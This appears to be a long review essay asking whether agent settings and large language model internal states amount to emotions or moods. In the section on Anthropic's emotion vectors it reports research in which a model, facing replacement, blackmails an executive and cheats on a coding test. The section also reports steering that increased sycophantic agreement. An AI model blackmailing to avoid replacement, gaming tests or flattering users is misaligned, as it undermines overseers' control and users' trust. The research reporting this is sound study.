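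Suppose someone is watching television alone in an empty house and hears a door open. Fright interrupts what they are doing, and they stay watchful for some time afterwards. Nobody had to reason out which processes to stop. Oatley and Johnson-Laird think that such modes begin when a person's evaluation of how well a plan is going changes, whether or not they are aware of it:

| Emotion | What has happened | What the mode favours |
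|---|---|---|
| Happiness | steps towards the goal are succeeding | continuing, with small changes |
| Sadness | a major plan has failed or its goal is gone | doing nothing, or looking for a new plan |
| Anxiety | something threatens survival | stopping, watching, perhaps escaping |
| Anger | something blocks an active plan | trying harder or attacking |
| Disgust | something tastes wrong | rejecting it or withdrawing |

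This theory contains every part of the definition. But Oatley and Johnson-Laird consider a mode necessary but not sufficient for a full emotion. In adults, an emotion typically also includes a conscious evaluation of what has happened, bodily changes and expression.

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner built a related idea into simulated agents. In his PSI theory, a few modulators govern how an agent perceives and plans. They include its general activation, the level of detail it uses, and a selection threshold that sets how easily a new goal can displace the current one. In this theory, an emotion is a pattern of modulator values together with the needs behind it. An angry agent, for example, is highly activated, ignores detail and sticks to its goal.

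None of these modulators is a term in a learning rule. A bird with a high selection threshold would fly past a bush full of berries on its way to the tree, whatever its learning rate α. Dörner's theory therefore supports the general idea that emotions are settings, but it gives no special role to the settings on Doya's list.

Dominik Bach and Peter Dayan proposed in 2017 that emotions are connected with algorithms for survival. Calculating the best action in a dangerous situation takes too much computation, so they suggest that brains use pre-programmed algorithms that give approximate answers. A bird under a hawk's shadow freezes or flees depending on something simple, such as how close the hawk is, rather than comparing every possible flight path. *A Formal Valuation Framework for Emotions and Their Control* (2017) considers what guides the use of such approximations, which range from innate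 responses to planning with a model of the world. On this view, a frightened animal may switch to a different way of deciding, whereas an agent that only changes β still decides in the same way, but more or less randomly.

The most widely applicable criteria come from the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species*, argue that emotional behaviour expresses an internal state, and that such states have general properties in common across different emotions. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, explain the four main ones:

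- **Valence.** The states come in opposites, such as those that make an animal approach and those that make it withdraw.
- **Scalability.** A stronger stimulus produces a stronger response or a different one. Squid and octopuses stay camouflaged when a threat is mild, but squirt ink and shoot away when it grows.
- **Persistence.** The state outlasts its cause. Fruit flies stay unusually active after a series of air puffs, and more or stronger puffs prolong the effect.
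- **Generalisation.** A state caused by one event changes responses to unrelated ones.

There is evidence for all four in simple animals. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* cites a study in which repeatedly winning or losing fights changed how flies crossed gaps and explored objects. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode* makes a similar case for a roundworm with about 300 neurons, which keeps fleeing after a shock and ignores food. When high oxygen makes the same kind of worm move fast, it still recognises food and stays near it, so speed alone doesn't explain why the shocked worm ignores food.

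Anyone who doubts that worms have emotions will therefore find the criteria easy to meet. The psychologist Edmund Rolls defines emotions even more simply, as the states that rewards and punishers produce. His definition does not mention persistence or breadth, so an agent's settings would hardly matter. Paul and Mendl regard such definitions as tools for studying different layers of emotion and don't rank them.

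### Fatigue, caffeine and sleepiness

The wide reach of dopamine or serotonin is no evidence that either has a special connection with emotion. Fatigue, caffeine and sleepiness all change many processes for hours, but most people would not call them emotions. *Whole-organism behavioral profiling reveals a role for dopamine* lists chemicals that promote wakefulness, arousal, hunger and anxiety, and notes that the neurons releasing neuromodulators typically send fibres to many brain regions. According to *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, sleep and active movement also appear as stable patterns of activity across several regions.

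Oatley and Johnson-Laird accept that some modes, such as careful planning and daydreaming, are not emotional. They also distinguish emotions from hunger and pain.

The natural reply is that the definition requires the agent to evaluate a situation. Caffeine doesn't meet this requirement, because it makes someone more alert whether their day is going well or badly. Two equally long flights, one to a full tree and one to a bare tree, would test whether the bird's settings meet it. If the settings change by the same amount after both flights, they depend on something like tiredness, but a difference would show that they depend at least partly on how the trip turned out.

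This reply works better for emotions than for moods. In *What Feelings Can't Do*, Sizer (2006) notes that moods, like fatigue, usually have no identifiable trigger and may come from an accumulation of events. The philosopher Muk Wong has proposed that mood monitors a person's energy in relation to what their surroundings demand. In *Mood as More Than a Monitor of Energy*, McGuire objects that a single quantity cannot explain why people are anxious on one occasion and irritable or contented on another. McGuire suggests adding appraisals of how an event affects a person's goals, how much control they have and whether they can cope.

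Some artificial "emotions" don't count as emotions under this distinction. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe humanoid robots that become cautious as their batteries run down, and call this anxiety-like, though it could just as well be hunger-like or fatigue-like.

*Learning Evolving Latent Strategies for Multi-Agent Language Systems without Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an "Emotion Agent" with a mood score between 0 and 2. The score starts at 1, rises by 0.5 when the agent finds food, falls by 1 when it steps on a trap, and falls by 0.05 every round. Twenty uneventful rounds therefore lower it as much as a trap does. One would expect a mood to drift back towards neutral when nothing happens, but this score keeps falling. It also directly scales the agent's stamina and speed, which again suggests fatigue.

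*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) cites Joseph LeDoux's finding that signals from the senses can reach the amygdala without passing through the cortex. An evaluation can therefore be fast and crude, and it would be unfair to reject a comparison of two reward averages as an evaluation merely because it is simple.

Making an agent's evaluations more elaborate does not always improve them. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a learning agent that computes six appraisals as it acts. One measures how relevant the situation is to the agent's goal, and another measures how well the situation fits that goal. Both depend on the distance to the goal, one using grid steps and the other a straight line. If the goal is a tree three steps east and four steps north, the distances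 are 7 and 5. Each step towards the tree raises both appraisals. A hawk beside the tree should make the situation highly relevant and very bad, but it would barely change either appraisal.

### Valence, objects and action tendencies

Even a broad and lasting response to an evaluated event may lack features that most emotions have, such as valence. A learning rate of 0.5 is neither good nor bad, and it could follow good or bad news. In the Doya-DaYu agent, α can rise whether a bush has become much richer or much poorer, because both changes can make the agent's estimates more uncertain.

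Defenders of the view that these settings are emotions or moods can look for valence in the signal that adjusts the setting, such as the difference between recent and long-term reward in Khamassi and Tzafestas's agent. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free Energy Principle*, define valence similarly, as the rate at which free energy falls. Free energy roughly measures how badly an agent's model accounts for what it senses. If a bird's free energy drops from 8 to 5 over three steps, its valence is +1 per step, although 5 may still be high.

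This definition gives valence to agents that receive no reward, but it also has the odd consequence that a bird would have positive valence while it gradually learned that a hawk comes every day at noon. Supporters of the free energy approach can avoid this by building the bird's preferences into its model, so that a hawk always counts as surprising. Valence then depends largely on what the designer puts into the model.

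Emotions are also usually about something, as a bird's fear is about the hawk, but β has no such object. Moerland and colleagues describe anger as the result of judging that a situation harms one's goals, holding someone responsible for it, and feeling at least some power over it. A reward average doesn't record what lowered it, so it can't identify a target for anger.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory suggests how settings that have no object could gain one. In their theory, the emotion signal also has no object, and a separate evaluation supplies it. An agent could likewise store the event that changed its settings and use that record when deciding what to do. Few of the agents with adjustable settings do this.

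The lack of an object is less of a problem for moods. Sizer holds that moods have no object. Kos (2024), in *Can Non Intentional Moods Be Rational*, lists philosophers who disagree, some of whom think moods are about one's whole situation. A long-run average of reward fits both views, because it isn't about any one bush but does reflect how the bird is doing in general.

The last missing feature is a tendency to act in a particular way. Fear inclines a bird to flee, whereas a higher β only makes it more likely to do what it already values most. If the bird values feeding at 2 and fleeing at 1, it feeds 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. If fear only raised β, this bird would be more likely to keep feeding. The discount factor γ is a little more specific, because a low γ favours whatever brings reward soon, but that could be eating a berry or escaping.

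*Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* (2026) describes how emotions can change a person's goals and narrow the actions they consider. In its example, Ada had planned to watch television, but an argument leaves her ashamed. She now wants to escape the feeling, and she considers drinking, trying another way to calm down, or going home to talk. Oatley and Johnson-Laird likewise think an emotion brings up a small set of goals and plans, which makes it more flexible than a reflex and more focused than daydreaming. Changing β differs from emotion in both accounts because it leaves every option available.

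An agent could have action tendencies if its signal acted directly on its options, as CarlRoomba's simulated serotonin does. Moods may not need such specific tendencies, because a gloomy person isn't necessarily inclined to do any particular thing.

The definition therefore needs to be stricter for emotions than for moods. An emotion should be a response to a particular event, have valence, and favour some goals or actions over others. A mood needs valence and persistence, but not an identifiable cause or a specific action tendency. Both should change several processes, which is the condition most artificial agents fail.

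### What "global" means when there is one learning rule

A change in the learning rate α can affect every connection in a network. Doubling α in a network with a million connections makes a million updates twice as large. The connections are all undergoing the same process, so the number affected does not make the change global.

A signal can be broad in at least three ways. It can reach many places, such as connections or brain regions. It can affect many situations, which is what Anderson and Adolphs mean by generalisation. It can also change many different processes, such as learning, attention, memory and movement. A single learning rate reaches very many places and affects very many situations, but it changes only one process.

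*Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) presents a theory in which a single control signal sets the learning rate to maximize reward over time, after allowing for effort. The paper cites Doya's 2002 paper and connects the signal with neuromodulators. Such a signal could be very useful, but it acts only by changing how fast the agent learns.

The textbook forager has no separate attention, memory or perception. It is given its state, stores a value for it, and picks an action. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's signals coordinate competing processors, which the forager lacks, so such a signal would be of little use to it. By contrast, *Internal State* describes how signals from an animal's body alter neural circuits at the first stage of sensing, which can change how attractive or noticeable a smell is before the rest of the brain processes it.

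A change to one setting can have further effects without being global. If γ falls, the bird's values change, and so do its errors and choices. If we counted every knock-on effect, any change to an agent would be global. An experimenter could separate direct effects on choice from knock-on ones by holding the values fixed while lowering γ. In the textbook agent, the bird's choices would then stay the same, because γ affects them only through the values. If a hawk's shadow changed attention, memory and choice directly, holding one of them fixed would leave the other changes in place.

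Learning (α), choosing (β) and weighing the future (γ) can reasonably count as three processes, so an agent in which one appraisal changed all three parameters together would have a somewhat broad state. Doya's later writing on unpredictable environments suggests such an agent. The Doya-DaYu agent changes two of the three parameters with one measure of uncertainty. Von Haugwitz's agents adjust all three, but each emotion adjusts only one, so these agents have several narrow controls rather than one broad state.

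A paper can also describe controls with broad effects without using the language of emotion. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* describes a model in which a loop between part of the frontal cortex and the brainstem sets both the learning rate and how much physical or mental effort to make, in order to optimise decisions in different environments.

Newer designs, such as the AI agent memory system in *ZenBrain* (2026), have more processes to coordinate. ZenBrain has four simulated neuromodulators. Noradrenaline sets the learning rate, dopamine controls exploration, serotonin sets how patiently the system consolidates memories, and acetylcholine sets how much attention it gives to new information. All four respond to internal prediction errors, so one surprise could change all four processes. Whether this amounts to a single state depends on whether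 the neuromodulators usually change together in recognisable patterns, as Dörner's theory would require.

*The DIME Architecture* (2026) goes further by proposing a "marker field" that would change how strongly active patterns respond, how fast connections change, how much the system explores, whether it relies more on memory or prediction, and how much evidence it needs before deciding. An agent built this way would meet the breadth condition better than one with only a variable β.

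Most working systems give emotion a narrower role. Li and colleagues discuss designs in which emotion-like signals affect perception, memory and decisions, but most of their examples involve only one of these stages. One memory network groups stored items by emotional as well as ordinary similarity. It reached 51.1% accuracy on one dataset and 89.3% on another, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% for versions without the emotional part. In other systems, emotion changes a robot's speed or the order of its tasks.

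Belkaid and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional metacontrol of attention*, built a robot that becomes frustrated when it cannot do a visual search task and bored when the task is too easy. Both states change what it pays attention to, which improved its performance and helped it get out of deadlocks. Unlike the reward-average agents, this robot evaluates its own competence and distinguishes two ways things can go wrong.

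### Six systems compared

In *Analysis of a model of emotions*, Moffat, Frijda and Phaf proposed comparing emotion programs with an explicit list of requirements, and applied such a list to a program called ACRES. The table compares six systems in the same way, using Anderson and Adolphs's properties and the number of processes. In the table, the reward-average tuner is Khamassi and Tzafestas's system, the affect-labelled agent is Broekens's maze agent, the neurorobot is CarlRoomba, and the self-modulating network is Backpropamine in its cue task.

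| System | Responds to an evaluated event | Valence | Persistence | Scalability | Generalisation | Processes changed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decay schedule | no | no | no event to outlast | no | no event to carry over | learning, sometimes choice |
| Adam optimiser | only to error gradients | no | yes | yes | little | learning |
| Reward-average tuner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | exploration |
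| Affect-labelled agent | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | exploration |
| Neurorobot | yes, by built-in rules | yes | yes | partly | yes | choice of behaviour, response to later events |
| Self-modulating network | yes | unclear | brief | unclear | not tested | plasticity |

The schedule takes no account of events, so it fails at once.

Adam is a more useful test because it responds to what happens. It keeps running averages of each connection's gradient, which is how steeply, and in which direction, the error changes with that connection's weight. A large gradient makes later steps smaller, and with the usual settings about half of its influence on the average of squared gradients remains after 700 steps. The effect therefore persists, and it grows with the size of the gradient. But a positive gradient means only that the weight should go down, not that anything is going badly, and each connection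 has its own averages. Persistence and scalability are therefore easy to obtain without anything resembling emotion.

Doya's identification of emotion with the metalearning system is too broad. By that standard, the Adam optimizer would be emotional because it adjusts its own step sizes without help from a supervisor.

The reward-average tuner and Broekens's agent have almost identical rows, although only one has an emotional label. Both have all four of Anderson and Adolphs's properties. If the tuner's short average covers about ten trips, a windfall of ten extra berries raises it by 1, and about half of that rise remains seven trips later. Meanwhile, the bird explores less everywhere, including at sites unrelated to the windfall.

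*Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes emotional systems as having a "fan-in", which makes the state depend on something more abstract than the look or sound of a stimulus, and a "fan-out", which coordinates many responses. The reward averages have a strong fan-in, since berries, water and praise can all raise them, but almost no fan-out.

By contrast, CarlRoomba's fan-in is crude. Repeated events add up, but a hard collision counts the same as a near miss. Its fan-out is better because one chemical affects several responses, though the robot has no learning or memory for the chemical to alter.

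Backpropamine meets fewer of the criteria, because its signal is brief and the sign has no fixed meaning.

Twelve simulated neurons are thus enough to come close to meeting criteria that some researchers have used to argue for emotion in worms. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Emotions Are Functional States*, define emotions by their functional properties, which makes it hard to exclude a robot just because it is a machine. Fellous (2004), in *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions*, argues that if animals have emotions, robots can have them too.

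There is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, and it doesn't depend on what the worm and the robot are made of. Researchers who find persistence and generalisation in a worm's internal state, which they did not design, can reasonably expect that state to have other features of emotion they have not yet tested. Krichmar built persistence into CarlRoomba, so finding it there gives no reason to expect anything more. The four properties work well as evidence in animals, but if they were a complete definition, a designer could make almost any machine meet it by building them in.

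### The case for each verdict

Of the six, CarlRoomba has the best claim to emotion, because particular events put it into a lasting state that favours withdrawal or approach. This claim holds only if Anderson and Adolphs's properties are sufficient for emotion, and if a bright camera image counts as a threat because the programmer treated it as one. On Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, the robot has at most a simple mode, with no further evaluation of what has happened. Belkaid and colleagues' robot has a better form of evaluation, but it mainly affects the robot's attention. A robot that combined this evaluation with CarlRoomba's lasting states, and also learned and remembered differently after a threat, would have a much stronger claim to a functional emotion.

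The reward-average agents have a better claim to a functional mood than to an emotion. Their signal is slow, has valence, isn't about any one event, and changes how the agent chooses without specifying what it chooses. This conclusion relies on Sizer's theory, but Sizer's moods bias memory, attention and other processes, while in these agents the signal changes only exploration. McGuire's objection also applies, because one average can make an agent's mood better or worse but cannot make it anxious rather than irritable. The agents can fairly be described as having a mood with one effect, if that isn't taken to imply the others. The claim would be stronger if the same average also changed which past visits the agent recalled and what it noticed.

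The schedule, Adam and, at present, Backpropamine are only controls, because they have no lasting, valenced response to how things are going. The fact that engineers can explain a system as a controller isn't enough to rule out emotion, since Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe emotions themselves as part of a system for managing goals. A bird is no less afraid if a complete account of how its fear redirects its attention, memory and movement also describes a control system.

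## Emotion-like states in large language models

A large language model such as Claude or ChatGPT controls none of Doya's settings in ordinary use. Developers usually freeze its connection weights before release, so no learning rate (α) applies, and its rule for choosing words has no discount factor (γ). The model does have an inverse temperature (β), because it scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and chooses among them by the softmax rule. But β is 1 divided by a temperature that a developer or user sets, and bad news in the conversation does not change that temperature.

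Bad news alters the activity inside a large language model. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have found patterns in this activity that correspond to emotions and affect what the model does.

### How the emotion vectors were found

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling each one. They recorded the activity of the model's artificial neurons as it processed each story, and averaged it from the 50th token onwards.

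An emotion's vector is the average neuron activity in stories about that emotion minus the average across stories about all the emotions. If two neurons average 3 and 1 in stories about fear but 1 and 1 across all the stories, the fear vector is (2, 0). The real vectors have far more entries, and the team also removed patterns common in unemotional text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though only the number in the message changed. The main dimension along which the 171 vectors differed correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81), and the second correlated with ratings of arousal, or intensity (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a simple analysis of the emotion words might reveal a similar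 structure.

### What happens when researchers add an emotion

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team added them to the model's activations, a method called steering. In one experiment, the model compared 64 activities in pairs, and the team converted its preferences into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's win rate against an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". This resembles a change in Q, the value of one option, more than a change in β.

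The team also tested whether emotions lead to misconduct. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This experiment used an earlier version of the model because the final one was too likely to notice that it was being tested. In another test, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could. It could cheat with a shortcut that worked for the test lists but not for lists in general.

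| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The added vector was only 5% as large as the model's typical activity. With a vector twice that size, the model cheated on seven impossible coding tasks about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered towards it.

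Valence alone does not explain these results, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A little anger increased it, but a lot reduced it, because the model then told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more likely to agree with users when it should have corrected them.

When the "desperate" vector led the model to cheat, the model's written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of emotion, so the vector can change a decision without changing the tone of the text.

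Steering shows how a vector can affect a model, which may differ from its normal effect. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study by Gilg and colleagues in which adding a "preference" vector changed a model's choices, but removing the vector barely changed its ordinary choices. There is somewhat better evidence that the "desperate" vector normally influences behavior. Prompts that led to more blackmail also activated the vector more strongly before the model began its reply, and subtracting the vector reduced blackmail. But subtraction can push activity below its neutral level, so it isn't the same as removing the vector's normal influence.

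### The search for a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to produce. This differs from a mood, which would keep the "desperate" vector active for a while after things go wrong. If a frantic user writes to the model, the "calm" vector may be inactive during the user's message and become active as the model starts a measured reply. The vectors' activity just before a reply predicts the reply's emotional content well (correlation of 0.87).

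Earlier events can still influence them. The team gave the model two messages about an anniversary party, which differed only in whether the marriage had been going well or badly. In the later layers of the network, the "happy" vector differed between the two even during the identical sentence about the party, and the difference was especially large just before the reply. This shows that context carries over, but the test spanned only one sentence, and moods usually last longer than that.

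The team also looked directly for a lasting state by training a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion from the model's activity, including when the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. With 15 emotions, guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The classifier was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time when the speaker discussed a neutral topic. But when the team applied it to ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

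The model uses the same vectors for the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story, and a separate set for the emotions of whoever is not speaking. Williams argues that the vectors may therefore be closer to beliefs about someone's emotions than to emotions themselves.

### Whether the vectors reorganise the model's processing

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross (2026) say they think the term "functional emotion" is too strong. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person deals with it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats, affects what people remember and makes them more motivated to escape. In their view, Claude's vectors change what the model produces without reorganising its processing in this way.

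They add that a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, because brain studies have not found a consistent pattern for each emotion. This point is less persuasive because those studies compared many people's brains, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues examined a single network. A direction in a network's activity is also a different kind of thing from an active brain region.

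The objection about processing is stronger, but part of it depends on what counts as processing. Goldenberg and Gross are right that every token passes through the same fixed sequence of computations. But language models also have an operation called "attention", which uses the model's current activity to recalculate how much it draws on each earlier token. An emotion vector could shift attention in this sense without changing the network's structure. The model could also take longer over a decision by writing more reasoning before it answers. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether their vectors have these effects. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) likewise concludes that steering shows the vectors have causal effects, but does not show that they change attention, memory and readiness to act together.

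An experiment by Han and colleagues, reported by Williams, comes closer to showing a change in processing. They trained a small language model with rewards and penalties in a maze described in text. They found a direction in its activity that separated success from failure and also responded when the model got maths problems right or wrong. When they steered the model towards failure, it repeatedly doubted and restarted its reasoning, refused more requests and became less confident in its answers. Steering had the same effects in models that had never trained on the maze. A single signal about how things are going changed several kinds of behaviour, somewhat as the difference between recent and long-term reward did in earlier agents. Williams points out that such a signal need not be valence, since a chess player can calmly recognise a losing position.

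### How an emotion could persist through attention

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) interpret the same vectors more favourably. They argue that a vector such as "desperate" biases behaviour throughout the system, because it affects coding, ethical reasoning, preferences and social interaction. They also argue that a model can maintain an emotional trajectory over a conversation by attending to what it computed earlier.

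This is possible because a language model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it computes for each token. When it produces a new token, its attention operation compares the current activity with the stored keys and retrieves a mixture of the matching values. If the "desperate" vector was active 300 tokens ago, the keys and values stored then could still affect the next token, even if the vector has been inactive since. Sofroniew and colleagues suggested the same possibility after they searched for a lasting state and did not find one.

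The best evidence that such traces matter concerns a model's character rather than its emotions. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) used a conversation that had gradually led the model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier replies by about 15% towards its usual assistant character. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a language model every time with it. On 12 other questions, its average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale where 9 meant fully in the new character. The experiment was small, with only one model and one conversation, but it shows that stored activity can influence a model's behaviour independently of the words.

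Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to reactivate an emotion at each step rather than keeping it active. They also take seriously the possibility that the vectors only imitate human emotion, since the model learned from human writing. The cheating results are compatible with imitation, because desperate people in stories also cut corners.

The two sides partly disagree about what "global" means. Chandaria and colleagues have good evidence that the vectors matter in many situations, while Goldenberg and Gross want evidence that one state changes many processes. Both sides could be right about the current evidence.

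### An experiment that could decide

A useful experiment would induce an emotion during one task and look for its effects in another. Researchers could steer a model towards "desperate" while it works on an impossible coding problem, then stop steering and give it an unrelated task. If they kept steering, any persistence would come from the steering rather than the model.

They would then compare two copies of the model. One would keep its stored keys and values, while the other would rebuild them from the same text without steering. Since both copies would have the same text, any consistent difference in behaviour would have to come from the stored keys and values. Transcripts in which the model cheated without showing emotion would be especially suitable.

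The second task should measure several processes:

- **Attention:** how much the model draws on threatening and harmless parts of a long document.
- **Memory:** whether it recalls more bad events than good ones from a balanced list.
- **Judgment:** how it interprets sentences that it normally reads as positive half the time. Williams proposes a test of this kind.
- **Speed:** how many tokens of reasoning it writes before it decides.

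The same comparison could test for changes in Doya's settings. Researchers could estimate the model's effective α and β from a series of choices with changing payoffs, as they do with rats, and γ from choices between sooner and later rewards. They would have to keep the sampling temperature fixed so that any change in β came from the model's scores.

Goldenberg and Gross's objection would still apply if the two copies differed only in emotional tone. The evidence for a functional emotion would be much stronger if attention, memory, judgment and speed all shifted in the copy that kept its stored activity, and the shift faded over the next few thousand tokens. Steering with a random vector of the same size should not produce the same pattern.

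Williams notes that human writing describes how gloomy people judge things, so a model could still show the expected biases by role-playing a gloomy character. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment while the model writes a story about someone else's desperation. If its later judgments as an assistant shifted just as much, that would suggest the state came from the emotional content of the text rather than the assistant's own situation.

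### Agents with an added mood or neuromodulator module

Some designers deliberately add emotion to language-model agents. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered the small model Qwen3-8B along the dimensions of valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They measured the effects on reasoning, writing and safety, and on how an agent planned, made decisions and carried them out. Some emotional states improved performance or safety, but stronger emotion did not always have a larger effect. In agents, the resulting biases accumulated over successive decisions.

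This is some evidence that one intervention can affect several stages of a task. But the researchers chose the emotion in advance and kept applying it. Like the temperature, it was a setting controlled from outside, so the experiment does not show that an agent would enter such a state in response to events.

Other agents do respond to events, but keep their mood outside the language model. In *Learning Evolving Latent Strategies for Multi-Agent Language Systems without Model Fine-Tuning*, five advisers with frozen weights try to influence where a controller moves on a map. One is the Emotion Agent, whose mood score determines how far the controller can move in each round. Ordinary code also keeps a table of action values for each adviser, updates it with a learning rule that includes α and γ, and passes the results to the language model as suggestions. The mood score does not affect α or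 γ.

Over six rounds, the controller took the Emotion Agent's advice about 40 times, compared with an average of about 38 times for the other four advisers. Only the Rational Agent's advice was taken more often. The paper concludes that the controller had learned that a good mood leads to faster movement and so to better results, but these counts are weak evidence for that. The Emotion Agent is also rewarded whenever the controller takes its advice, so it may have learned to be persuasive instead. To test the paper's explanation, the designer could disconnect mood from speed and see whether the controller stopped taking the Emotion Agent's advice.

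*ZenBrain* comes closest to Doya's list, but its published tests provide little evidence that its four simulated neuromodulators help. The neuromodulator module runs in a private production system, while the tests removed one component at a time from a simulation that used simplified stand-ins. Under a moderate memory load, 14 of the 15 components could be removed individually with no apparent difference. Under a heavier load, removing any one of nine components reduced quality in all ten runs, by up to 94%, and removing another improved it slightly.

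In a separate test with 500 questions about long conversations, ZenBrain answered 47.7% correctly, while the rival memory systems Letta and Mem0 scored 48.4% and 47.2%. A model that read the whole history scored 52.2% but needed about 110 times as much input text. This test used only ZenBrain's scoring component, so it did not measure the neuromodulators' effect. A direct test would run the complete agent twice, once with the four signals responding to events and once with each signal fixed at its average level.

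## Whether such a state could be felt

Suppose a run of bad luck puts an agent in a state that does everything a mood should, lasting for hours and changing how the agent learns, chooses and remembers. Whether the agent feels anything is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on which theory of consciousness is right. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that weighs several families of theories against evidence about a system. Its estimates of the chance that current language models are conscious ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how much the researchers trusted each family and how they interpreted the evidence.

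### Agents that represent their own state

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, use the example of someone who sees a snake at their feet. A circuit centred on the amygdala makes the person freeze and their heart race. It also triggers the release of neuromodulators that change processing across the brain. LeDoux and Brown call this a defensive survival circuit and argue that its activity is not itself felt as fear. In their account, the feeling depends on networks in the cortex:

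1. The brain combines the sight of the snake with memories about snakes. The person is not yet conscious of this combination.
2. The brain then represents this representation, which makes the person aware that something dangerous is there.
3. If the representation includes information about the person, they become aware that they themselves are in danger.
4. If it also includes their fear schema, which is what they have learned about fear and how they cope with it, they feel afraid.

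In this higher-order theory, a state becomes conscious only when another state represents it. According to *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* (2023), other cognitive theories also hold that survival circuits alone do not produce feelings, but they differ on what the cortex must add.

The main evidence is that survival circuits can respond without a reported feeling, and people can report a feeling when part of those circuits is damaged. When researchers show threatening pictures too briefly for people to see them, the amygdala responds and the body reacts, but people report no fear. People with a damaged amygdala react less to threats but can still feel afraid. However, the picture experiments rely on people's reports, and some philosophers think we can have experiences that we cannot report. LeDoux and Brown reject this view partly because such experiences would be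 hard to confirm or rule out.

Three versions of an artificial forager show what the theory requires. In each, a fall in recent reward produces a negative mood signal, which lowers β from 5 to 1. The agent then picks the tree over the bush on 59% of its trips, down from 86%.

- The plain agent has no access to its mood signal or to β. Its choices become more random, but nothing in the agent represents this change.
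- The mood-sensing agent receives its mood signal as an input, along with its location. It can learn to fly home when the signal is low, just as it might learn to fly home when the light is low.
- The self-labelling agent classifies its state as a bad mood and uses the label. It has learned that it abandons good bushes too early in this state, so it now makes two extra visits before giving up on one.

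| What LeDoux and Brown require for an emotion | Plain agent | Mood-sensing agent | Self-labelling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representation of the lower-level state | no | yes | yes |
| A further representation of that representation | no | no | doubtful |
| Information about itself | no | no | very little |
| Knowledge about the emotion | no | no | very little |

The self-labelling agent comes closest. Traditional higher-order theories require only a minimal reference to oneself, as in "I am in a bad mood", and the agent's label arguably provides one. LeDoux and Brown require a self-schema, meaning memories about who one is, what has happened to one, and how one tends to think, act and feel. The agent knows one fact about its own habits, which is only the beginning of a self-schema. It also uses its label without representing that label in turn. For both reasons, the agent as described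 probably doesn't meet their theory's requirements.

An engineer could add the missing parts quite easily. A log could record what has happened to the agent, a table could list what bad moods do, and another classifier could take the label as its input. Robots already do some self-monitoring. Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020), in *Tracking Emotions*, simulated a robot that learns how moving its camera changes what it sees. At intervals it measures its overall prediction error, fits a straight line to the recent values, and uses the slope to adjust how much random noise it adds to its movements. If five successive errors were 10, 9, 7, 6 and 5, the slope would be −1.3. One more line of code could label any negative slope "going well", but hardly anyone would conclude from this that the robot feels good.

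Defenders of the theory can accept that feelings are easy to build, or they can demand a much richer self-schema. The second response needs independent evidence that a richer self-schema affects feeling, for example from people with damaged autobiographical memory. Without such evidence, the demand would exclude simple robots without explaining why they lack feelings.

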